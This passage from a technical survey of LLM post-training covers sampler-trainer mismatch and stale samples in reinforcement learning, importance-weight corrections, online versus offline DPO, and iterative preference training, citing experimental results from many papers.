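SFT on a teacher's text can teach answers that the student never samples. Li and colleagues used it to improve a weak run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B, the same pair that collapsed in Cui and colleagues' experiment. They first fine-tuned the student on 200,000 teacher-written answers, then continued with on-policy distillation. The two models' preferred tokens overlapped much more from the start, training was stable, and the student kept outperforming one trained without the SFT stage. Cui and colleagues also found that starting with SFT reduces the collapse, because the student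 then produces fewer repetitive answers for the teacher to reward.

The rescued student was trained on far more data than the student it was compared with, so some of its lead may come from the extra training. Still, Thinking Machines used the same order in its replication, starting with SFT on another model's answers.

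## Reinforcement learning on slightly outdated samples

In most current RL systems, the policy that writes a response differs slightly from the policy that is trained on it, even though RL is usually called on-policy. One reason is that the model keeps changing while its responses wait to be used for training. The other is that developers generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. These differences are far smaller than those between two separate models, but they can still ruin a training run.

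### Stale samples

Generating responses takes up much of the time in RL. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup with a 32B model where it takes about 70%. If generation and training take turns, hardware sits idle. Asynchronous RL runs both at once, so the model trains on responses from an earlier version of itself. Many systems also split each batch of responses into several mini-batches and update the model after each one, so only the first update is on-policy.

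*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes staleness that builds up while the model writes a response from staleness that builds up while the finished response waits for the trainer. Long tasks make both worse. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some coding tasks take minutes and others hours or days, and that a single response can contain text from several versions of the model.

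Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how much staleness different algorithms tolerate. They trained a 410M-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, generating N mini-batches at a time and then making N updates, so a larger N meant staler samples. With PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used RL algorithm), results were about the same for N = 1 and N = 2 but got worse as N rose to 64. Runs with staler samples showed the same trade-off between quality and distance from the initial model, but moved along it more slowly.

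Online DPO, which samples two responses per prompt and trains on the pair, was the most robust to stale samples. It was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. Larger policies also tolerated more staleness, but larger reward models did not help.

Noukhovitch and colleagues found no loss in performance at a delay of one step. Their 8B Llama chatbot, trained with online DPO, beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time whether or not training was asynchronous, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On grade-school mathematics, a 1B model reached 52.6% in 129 minutes with asynchronous training and 52.2% in 218 minutes without it.

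### Same weights, different probabilities

Software built for generating text does so much faster than software built for training. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that, with a 7B model, the generation program vLLM produced text 12 times faster than a popular training library. Developers therefore copy the current weights into a program such as vLLM, sample responses there, and compute the updates elsewhere.

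The sampler and the trainer do the same calculation in theory, but computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions matters. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. The format can't represent 2.5, so 0.5 + 2 is rounded down to 2. The sampler produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel, and they often add the same numbers in different orders.

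Even a single program can give different results for the same input, because the order of its arithmetic may depend on how many requests it handles at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. This should produce the same answer every time, but it produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City."

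Rounding differences cause a further problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a small difference can change which subnetworks the model uses.

Sampling settings can add to the mismatch. Some samplers exclude unlikely tokens before drawing one, which raises the probabilities of the rest. If the software reports the original probabilities, the trainer gets the wrong numbers. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the distribution the sampler used.

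The mismatch is small on average. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports 0.0008 nats per token for a standard vLLM setup. But Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found individual tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the training software gave a probability of 0. They corrected vLLM's reported probabilities and raised the precision of its final layer, which reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

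### How small differences multiply

The standard correction is to weight each sample by its importance ratio. For a single token, the ratio is p/q, where p is the token's probability under the policy being trained and q is its probability under the sampler. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If the policy being trained is twice as likely as the sampler to write a response, that response has a weight of 2.

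This product of per-token ratios can become extreme. For a 500-token response, it is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, if every token has a ratio of 1.02, and about 0.00004 if every token has a ratio of 0.98. In practice, ratios above and below 1 partly cancel. If 250 tokens have each ratio, the product is about 0.90.

Longer responses still make the ratios more variable. When p and q are close, the variance of a token's ratio is roughly twice the KL divergence, so 0.0008 nats corresponds to a variance of about 0.0016. If tokens varied independently, the ratio for a response of T tokens would have a variance of 1.0016ᵀ − 1, which is about 1.2 for 500 tokens and almost 9 million for 10,000. The average ratio is always 1, so at 10,000 tokens a few responses would dominate the update.

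Stale samples cause the same problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track it with the effective sample size, commonly calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A hundred equally weighted responses have an effective sample size of 100. If one has a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1, the effective size is 199²/10,099, or about 3.9. They found that a collapse in this number reliably predicts noisier updates. Their method makes smaller updates when the number falls and adjusts the baseline against which it compares rewards. Training with this method remained stable on samples up to 128 steps old.

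### Clipping and truncation

PPO limits the effect of stale samples by clipping. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.40, the training software gave it 0.50 with the same weights, and an update has since raised it to 0.55. In many implementations, PPO's ratio compares the two training probabilities, which gives 0.55/0.50 = 1.10. If the clipping limit is 1.2 and the token belongs to a good answer, PPO stops raising its probability once it passes 0.60. PPO similarly limits how far it lowers the probabilities of tokens in bad answers. Clipping keeps the variance of the update low but biases it by discarding part of the learning signal.

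This ratio leaves out the mismatch between the programs, which is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 in the example. The full importance ratio is 1.10 × 1.25 = 1.375. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments with a 0.6B model, PPO remained stable when they refreshed the sampler only every 64 steps, but collapsed when they stored the sampler's numbers in a coarse 8-bit format. Dividing by the sampler's probability instead would include the mismatch, but PPO might then clip a token before the policy had changed at all.

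Yao and colleagues proposed a separate correction for the mismatch, truncated importance sampling. It multiplies each token's update by the mismatch ratio, up to a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 2, a ratio of 1.25 stays as it is, and a ratio of 50 counts as 2. A related method, masking, discards samples with ratios above the maximum. Both methods reduce variance but introduce some bias. In Yao and colleagues' tests, using the ratio without a maximum could make training crash. Truncation improved the training of a 32B model but made no consistent difference for a 1.5B model with a smaller mismatch.

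Correcting each token separately leaves another bias. A token's ratio adjusts for the choice of that token, but not for how likely the current policy is to produce the text before it. A sequence-level ratio, which multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in the response, corrects for both but has the variance problem described above.

A compromise is to judge a response by the geometric mean of its token ratios, which is 1.02 in the first example regardless of the response's length. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted a version of this, discarding responses based on their average mismatch. *Rollout Correction*, part of the popular RL framework verl, now also includes importance weights and rejection of mismatched samples as standard options.

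*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) compared several corrections on 1,460 mathematics problems, each of which a 1.5B model already solved 20% to 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. The table shows the best accuracy on these training problems. Where it lists two values, they come from two RL frameworks. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit number formats.

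| Method | Number format | Best accuracy (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73 / 84 | Collapsed |
| GRPO, truncated token ratios | BF16 | 82 / 88 | Collapsed |
| GRPO, masked sequence ratios | BF16 | 95 | Stable but slow |
| Simple policy gradient, full sequence ratios | FP16 | 99 | Stable |

The BF16 results show the trade-off between bias and variance. Training with token-level correction progressed quickly and then failed, while training with sequence-level correction was stable but slow. These corrections also need an extra pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds 25% to the compute used for training.

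### Removing the mismatch

Changing the number format addresses the cause of the mismatch. BF16, the usual choice for training, covers a wide range of values but rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16. Qi and colleagues found that switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. With FP16, the choice of RL algorithm made little difference, and training was also more stable with a 14B model and a mixture-of-experts model.

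FP16 is no slower than BF16, but its narrower range could cause problems in very large models. Another option is to keep BF16 for training and sample in a 32-bit format. This also stabilized training, but made sampling almost three times slower.

A more thorough solution is to make the sampler and trainer agree to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab did this by fixing the order of additions regardless of how many requests the software handles at once. In a speed test, this increased the time to generate 1,000 responses from 26 seconds to 42. In an RL experiment on mathematics, the reward collapsed around step 318 without correction. Training went smoothly with exact agreement, but also with ordinary sampling and importance weights, so exact agreement was not necessary in that case.

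*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives stronger evidence that rounding alone can cause a collapse. It compares vLLM with VeXact, a sampler that matches the training software exactly. A 30B mixture-of-experts model trained with vLLM improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753. On competition problems the model had not trained on, the final score was 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact. The experiment used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so staleness could not explain the difference.

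Exact agreement does nothing about staleness, however. An asynchronous system with a perfect sampler still trains on text from older weights.

### Why such small differences matter

RL can collapse over rounding errors, even though SFT works with text from an entirely different model. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this to what they call drift. Suppose a policy gives token A a probability of 0.50, but its sampler, because of rounding, gives it 0.51. If every response gets a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn. Yet A appears slightly too often in the samples, so the average update raises its probability in proportion to 0.51 − 0.50. The developer then copies the new weights to the sampler, and if it again favors A, the error grows.

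For a token with gradient s and reward R, the average update is:

E[R × s] = E[R] × E[s] + Cov(R, s)

The averages are over the sampler's choices at one position. The covariance is the useful term because it links tokens to rewards. The first term is the drift, which is zero when the sampler and trainer match. In SFT, the same drift leads the model to a stable target because the source of the text is fixed, whereas in online RL the target moves with the model.

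Marek and Ryabinin tested the effect of slightly outdated samples by making small changes to a sampler's weights. When they trained a 1.7B model only on successful responses, training was stable with a fixed sampler but became unstable when they kept updating the sampler. GRPO's group averages reduce the drift but do not remove it, because some response openings still lead to above-average rewards.

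Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average gradient under the sampler, which cancels the drift without using importance ratios. They tested it on a 30B model while storing the sampler's numbers at progressively lower precision. In the mildest case, training was stable without any correction and reached 58% accuracy. In the most severe case, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and all other methods less than 5%. When the sampler was very outdated, combining score centering with importance weights worked best.

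These experiments used an exaggerated mismatch and short responses to stand in for long training runs with a small mismatch. If drift accumulates, that could explain why practitioners' reports conflict. Marek and Ryabinin cite one group that found 8-bit sampling stable with a simple correction, and a Microsoft team whose runs diverged with 16-bit sampling.

### Visible and hidden failures

A collapse in training is easy to notice. When Liu, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with software tools, all four runs learned stably for a period and then failed, with a sudden explosion in gradient size. Some of these runs were on-policy by the usual description because they made only one update per batch.

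Other failures look like ordinary training. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, the stable BF16 run scored 34% on a mathematics competition, compared with 39% for FP16. Without the FP16 run, a developer could mistake 34% for the model's limit. Part of the gap may occur because training improves the policy as the training software computes it, while users get the policy as the sampling software computes it. During the first ten steps of an experiment with the vLLM baseline used by VeXact's developers, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the one the rewards called for, compared with none with VeXact.

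The usual monitoring can miss the problem as well. In a GRPO run with vLLM, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the measured KL divergence stayed close to that of a healthy run. That KL divergence compared the trainer only with its own earlier version. A measure that used the sampler's probabilities did rise in a second failing run. Qi and colleagues found that the gap between sampler and trainer grew before every collapse, so it is a useful warning sign.

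The safe amount of staleness varies between setups. The GRPO experiments by Qi and colleagues and those with VeXact made four updates per batch, Noukhovitch and colleagues' asynchronous runs used samples one step old, and *Stable Asynchrony* used samples up to 128 steps old with special corrections. The safe amount also depends on what the developer wants to protect. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, new samples once per epoch were nearly enough to prevent forgetting.

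The learning rate also affects how much staleness training can tolerate. For Llama models, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that training becomes unstable when the product of staleness and learning rate exceeds a roughly constant value, so samples twice as old require about half the learning rate. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds that smaller updates also reduce the numerical mismatch between the two programs. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead tightens PPO's clipping only for the stalest tokens, because a strict limit for all tokens would slow learning from fresh ones.

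## Preference optimization from fixed pairs and from fresh samples

For preference optimization, a developer can collect pairs of responses once, often from other models, or keep sampling new ones from the model as it trains. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, became popular because it works with a fixed dataset. In theory it should reach the same result as RL with a reward model. In most direct comparisons, however, training on fresh samples does better, and researchers disagree about why. Fixed pairs do better with some models and datasets.

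### From reward to loss

RL from preferences usually maximizes the average reward minus β × KL(policy‖reference). The reference is the model before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) derives DPO from the exact solution to this problem. For a prompt x and response y with reward r, the best policy is:

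π*(y | x) = πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for a language model. But solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x)/πref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards.

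DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a judge prefers response y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Replacing the rewards with log ratios gives the loss for one pair:

−ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺ | x)/πref(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x)/πref(y⁻ | x)] )

The loss falls as the probability ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one increases relative to the same ratio under the reference. In effect, the policy serves as its own reward model. If it matches the judge's preferences for every possible pair of responses, RL with the true reward would find the same policy.

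That argument holds only if the data covers the responses the policy can produce. Each term of the loss contains the probabilities of just two responses, so the loss doesn't directly constrain responses that aren't in any pair.

### A response missing from the data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The dataset shows that judges prefer A to B, and C never appears in it. With β = 1, DPO compares two policies as follows:

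| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Second policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, so their losses are equal. But the second policy produces C 90% of the time, and no judge has compared C with any other response.

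An RL run would sample C, which would reveal the difference between the two policies in two ways. The KL penalty, which RL estimates from the policy's own samples, is larger for the second policy. The reward model would also score C, but it was trained on the same pairs, so its score for C is an extrapolation. If it scores C 0.59 below A, the first policy is optimal, and if it scores C 2.01 above A, the second one is. Fresh samples therefore help in this example only if the reward model extrapolates reasonably to C.

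Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about this problem in *The Importance of Online Data*. Their global coverage condition requires that no policy make any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. DPO needs this condition because, without it, a policy can fit the rewards accurately on the reference's responses and still put probability on a response that the reference never gives, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference's responses.

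For RL, the limit has to hold only for policies within a certain KL of the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RL policy's KL is at most 2R/β, so the policy stays within that region. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores could make RL fail in the same way as DPO, but developers routinely clip or normalize rewards.

A language model assigns every response some probability, so a limit always exists, but it is too large to be useful. If the reference assigns each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and C must be at least 10³⁰.

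The theorem suggests a fix that needs no new labels. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss but also samples fresh responses to estimate the KL penalty. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8B model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL from the reference of 49, compared with 69. HyPO's win rates were still below those reported for PPO, so the better penalty probably explains only part of RL's advantage.

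### What the model does with improbable responses

A neural network can't adjust the probabilities of A, B and C independently, because the same parameters determine all three. This can help. If A is better than B because it is clearer, training may make clear responses more likely, including an even clearer one that was not in the data. Song and colleagues construct a simple example in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and shifts that probability to a better third one. Without such shared structure, DPO can favor a worse response.

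*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that answer questions about images, seems to contradict this by claiming that DPO can never teach a response that the reference would never produce. The claim is true of the exact solution, where a reference probability of zero stays zero. But that solution assumes full coverage, and Song and colleagues' counterexample shows that a policy trained on limited pairs can give such a response positive probability.

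A weaker version of the claim is sound, because DPO can give a pair almost no weight while the model would still practically never write the preferred response. DPO weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is the difference inside the loss. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however improbable its responses. Suppose the preferred response starts with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and training raises it to 10⁻¹⁰. With β = 0.1 and no change to the rejected response, m is 0.1 × ln 10²⁰ ≈ 4.6, and the weight falls to 0.01.

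### Comparing online and offline training at equal KL

Much of the later work tries to explain an experiment that Tang, Guo and colleagues reported in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Their main policy had 770 million parameters. An 11B preference model stood in for human judges and relabeled the response pairs in four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs judged fresh samples from the policy. Both methods used the same loss, IPO, a close relative of DPO, but their samples came from different sources.

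Training too long against an imperfect judge eventually makes a policy worse, so comparing methods only at the end of training could be misleading. Tang and colleagues instead compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Online training generally did better at the same KL and reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, even though the researchers tuned only the offline runs extensively. Its lead was larger on the summarization and helpfulness datasets than on the other two.

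To test whether the online policy did better because it saw a wider range of responses, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. On most datasets, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, but on the chat dataset it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to come from exactly the current model. This agrees with Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that online DPO tolerates stale samples well.

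Training offline on better responses did not close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, which was much better than the starting model, offline training barely improved on the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs from two later policies. The data's closeness to the model being trained mattered more than the quality of the responses.

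A third explanation was that offline policies might be worse at telling good responses from bad. This is testable because a DPO or IPO policy implies a reward for every response. The separate preference models were more accurate than the policies. But offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies ranked slightly under half correctly and still wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. No policy ranked pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance.

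Offline training made even the preferred responses less likely, more so than online training did. A policy can reduce the loss by lowering the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one's falls further. In online training, the current policy generates both responses, so the loss shifts probability between responses that matter for its behavior.

Replacing IPO with SFT on the better response of each pair still left a gap between online and offline training on most datasets, but shuffled online data now did as well as online training, so the range of responses seems to matter more with this loss. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11B parameters. Tang and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, so their experiments can't show whether the gap eventually closes.

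*CroCo* (2026) found a similar gap with real DPO when training EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs in several languages. Pairs from another model, aya-3B, improved scores by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, whereas DPO on EuroLLM's own pairs did better in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the pairs rather than to their quality. But aya-3B is the smaller model, so weaker responses may have contributed.

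### Why sampling should help at all

The online policies in Tang and colleagues' experiment had no additional information about the judge's preferences, because their preference model learned from the same pairs as the offline policies and the fresh samples came from the policies themselves. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) state this puzzle precisely in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*: neither a reward model nor sampling can add information about the original preferences, and a reward model can lose some.

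Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same set of optimal policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the model be able to represent the best policy, but it does not require coverage. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result. In the example with A, B and C, DPO could end up at either policy, and so could RL, depending on how its reward model happened to score C. Song and colleagues assume limits on the reward model's scores, while Swamy and colleagues let it express any reward that DPO's implied reward can.

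In practice the two approaches still gave different results. The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used small Pythia models and the Reddit summaries. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained it on the best and worst. The reward model was trained on the same human preferences that offline DPO used. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

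| Training | 1.4B model (%) | 2.8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO after SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Offline DPO and online DPO after SFT took the same number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. The "online" samples came from a single round of sampling before training, so they were fully on-policy only at the first update.

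Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations, including better regularization and easier optimization, and found evidence against each as a full explanation. They favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. A reward model only has to learn what makes a summary good, while an offline policy has to learn how to write one from the same limited data. RL then searches for a policy that the reward model scores highly, which limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline training could in principle search the same set, but nobody has a practical way to impose the restriction directly.

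If they are right, reward models should not need to be as large as the policy. When they used reward models to choose the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as one of equal size, and a larger one brought no clear benefit.

The explanation also predicts that online training loses its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, models wrote two-word summaries, which are nearly as easy to write as to judge. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO 23.2%, a much smaller difference than before. Another test made judging harder by scoring each summary on how many words it shared, in order, with a hidden human summary. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. In this test, offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352.

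These are good tests because they could have failed, but other explanations predict the same results. A fixed dataset covers a much larger share of all two-word summaries than of long ones, which could narrow the gap. In the hidden-summary test, the gap could also have narrowed because the fixed pairs were the model's own samples. However, online training kept its lead in the paper's other experiments when the researchers varied the source of the pairs, which counts against this second explanation.

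### New labels as well as new samples

Online training has a clearer advantage when a reliable judge labels each new batch, because the labels then add information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes DPO in that setting. A policy trained on the first batch is closer to the target, so its next samples include more of the responses that distinguish good policies from each other, and training on those samples brings the policy closer still.

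On-policy DPO needs roughly C × ln(1/ε) labeled pairs, where C measures how poorly the nearby policies cover the target and ε is the acceptable error. Offline learning from the starting model's samples can need C/ε². At ε = 0.01, the factors multiplying C are about 4.6 and 10,000. Pairs from a different source would have their own value of C, so the theory does not imply that the model's own samples are always the best initial data.

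The proof assumes a simplified policy, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a judge whose labels reflect the true preferences. The last assumption explains why the result favors sampling so much more than Swamy and colleagues' equivalence does, because there the new labels come from a reward model trained on the old ones. In Kim and colleagues' language model experiments, on-policy DPO also outperformed off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

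### Models that learn more from fixed pairs

A model can't learn much from fresh samples if it rarely writes good ones. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds and tried every order of fixed and fresh pairs. The fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many models. The fresh pairs came from the model at the start of each round, and the same preference model labeled all the data. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

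| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Zephyr-7B (%) | Phi-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed | Fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Fresh | Fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Fresh | Fresh | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from fresh pairs and 3.1 from fixed ones. Zephyr gained more from fixed pairs, 12.7 points compared with 5.6 from fresh ones. Phi-2, the smallest model, got slightly worse with fresh pairs, but its scores changed too little to be strong evidence either way.

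After a first round on fixed pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on fresh pairs but only 3.0 from a second round on more fixed pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment has two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and benefits most from a wide variety of responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes fairly good responses and learns most from high-quality ones.

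To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and Zephyr had written none of them. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own samples and less than half as much as UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, far more than a second round of fixed pairs but less than the 12.5 from Zephyr's own samples. Quality thus explains much of the benefit of fresh pairs in the second stage, and the remaining 3.9 points may come from the pairs being on-policy.

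Sun and colleagues propose choosing between the two sources by having the preference model compare responses from the model being trained with those in the fixed dataset. If the trained model's responses win more than half the time, the developer should use fresh pairs. At the start, Llama-3 won 62% of these comparisons and Phi-2 won 23%. Zephyr went from 40% to 66% after a round on fixed pairs. The rule matched most of the results but failed for Zephyr after a round on fresh pairs, when Zephyr won 58% of comparisons but still improved more with fixed pairs. The answer also depends on the dataset and the judge, so a model can be in the first stage for one dataset and the second for another.

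### Fixed pairs from a better model

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, introduced QRPO, which learns from absolute scores instead of comparisons. To compare it fairly with DPO and two other methods, they trained each method in six setups. They used the dataset's pairs, the best and worst of six samples from the model, or two of the six chosen at random, each with and without prior SFT on the dataset's preferred responses. The paper calls the model's samples "off-policy" because they came from a single round, and uses "offline" only for the dataset's own responses.

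One dataset, Magpie-Air, contains responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than both starting models. The other, UltraFeedback, contains responses that are generally worse than those of the starting models. The table shows DPO results as the average reward model score multiplied by 1,000. Each figure is the best from nine combinations of learning rate and β.

| Training data | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
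|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 149.3 | 157.4 | 127.8 | 133.5 |
| Fixed pairs | 187.1 | 176.4 | 144.5 | 136.8 |
| Own samples, best and worst | 173.4 | 180.3 | 148.0 | 147.5 |
| Own samples, random two | 177.4 | 179.1 | 147.0 | 144.1 |
| SFT, then fixed pairs | 191.2 | 187.2 | 143.9 | 140.2 |
| SFT, then own best and worst | 187.4 | 186.9 | 144.2 | 146.9 |
| SFT, then own random two | 187.2 | 185.9 | 143.0 | 144.1 |

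Four methods and two models made eight cases per dataset. The selected model was trained on fixed pairs in seven cases on Magpie-Air, and on its own samples in seven cases on UltraFeedback. Fixed pairs can therefore be the better choice when a stronger model wrote them. But all seven models selected with fixed pairs on Magpie-Air started with SFT on the preferred responses. This makes a model more like the one that wrote the pairs, so the pairs become less off-policy. Without SFT, Mistral did better with its own samples even on Magpie-Air, and with SFT the two sources gave it almost equal results.

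The comparison on UltraFeedback is harder to interpret because the reward model that measured the results had also labeled the models' own samples, while GPT-4 had labeled the fixed pairs. Some of the advantage of the models' own samples may therefore come from using the same reward model for labeling and evaluation. The researchers also trained only once with each combination of settings, so small differences are weak evidence.

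The best data also depended on β. When Matrenok and colleagues trained Llama on Magpie-Air with QRPO at β = 0.1, the model's own samples worked better than the dataset's responses, given enough additional samples for estimating the rewards. At β = 0.003, which lets the model change much more, the dataset's responses gave the best result overall. One plausible reason is that a large β keeps the final policy near the starting model, whose samples already cover the responses the final policy is likely to give. With a small β, the policy can move far enough to resemble the stronger model. Matrenok and colleagues warn that weak regularization (a small β) works best on narrow tasks, and expect it to be unstable in large training pipelines.

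### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO is a compromise between fixed pairs and continuous sampling. The developer samples several responses per prompt from the current model, has a judge or reward model rank them, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The updated model then generates the next batch of responses, which replaces data that has become off-policy, and often becomes the new reference model. Matrenok and colleagues cite the example of Llama 3, which Meta trained for several rounds of DPO with β = 0.1. The case for such methods goes back at least to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which argues that a fixed dataset is unlikely to cover enough responses for the strongest models.

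The first round can use data the model didn't generate. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Zephyr reached 33.3% with fixed pairs followed by fresh ones, compared with 19.2% with two fresh rounds. Weak students in on-policy distillation also did better after SFT on the teacher's answers. But a fresh round after a fixed one can also lower performance. With SLiC-HF, a different preference loss, Llama-3 fell from 28.9% after the fixed round to 12.7% after the fresh one.

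When sampling is expensive, a developer may stop after one round. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent to do research by searching the web. Online RL is expensive for such an agent because every attempt requires many searches. After SFT, the model made several attempts at each task, and a scorer identified the two best and two worst. The researchers paired each good attempt with each bad one, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total, and ran ordinary offline DPO on them. These pairs were on-policy at the first update, like the pairs that worked best in Tang and colleagues' offline experiments.

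More rounds of training don't guarantee further improvement. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online preference optimization mainly reshapes what a model already does, because it can learn only from responses the model produces. Kim and colleagues point out that repeated training on one AI judge's labels can also overfit to that judge. In their experiments, some existing methods got worse with more rounds. They propose choosing response pairs in advance by how informative they are and mixing them with the model's own samples. In their simplified setting, this approach needs only two rounds and doesn't depend on the starting model's coverage.

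## Reward models that score text unlike their training data

RL and online preference optimization train a policy on its own text, but the scores often come from a reward model fitted once on a fixed set of preference pairs. As the policy changes, its responses look less like the ones in those pairs, so the reward model's training data becomes increasingly off-policy.

### Fitting a reward model

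A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Developers fit it under the Bradley–Terry assumption described in the previous section. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is:

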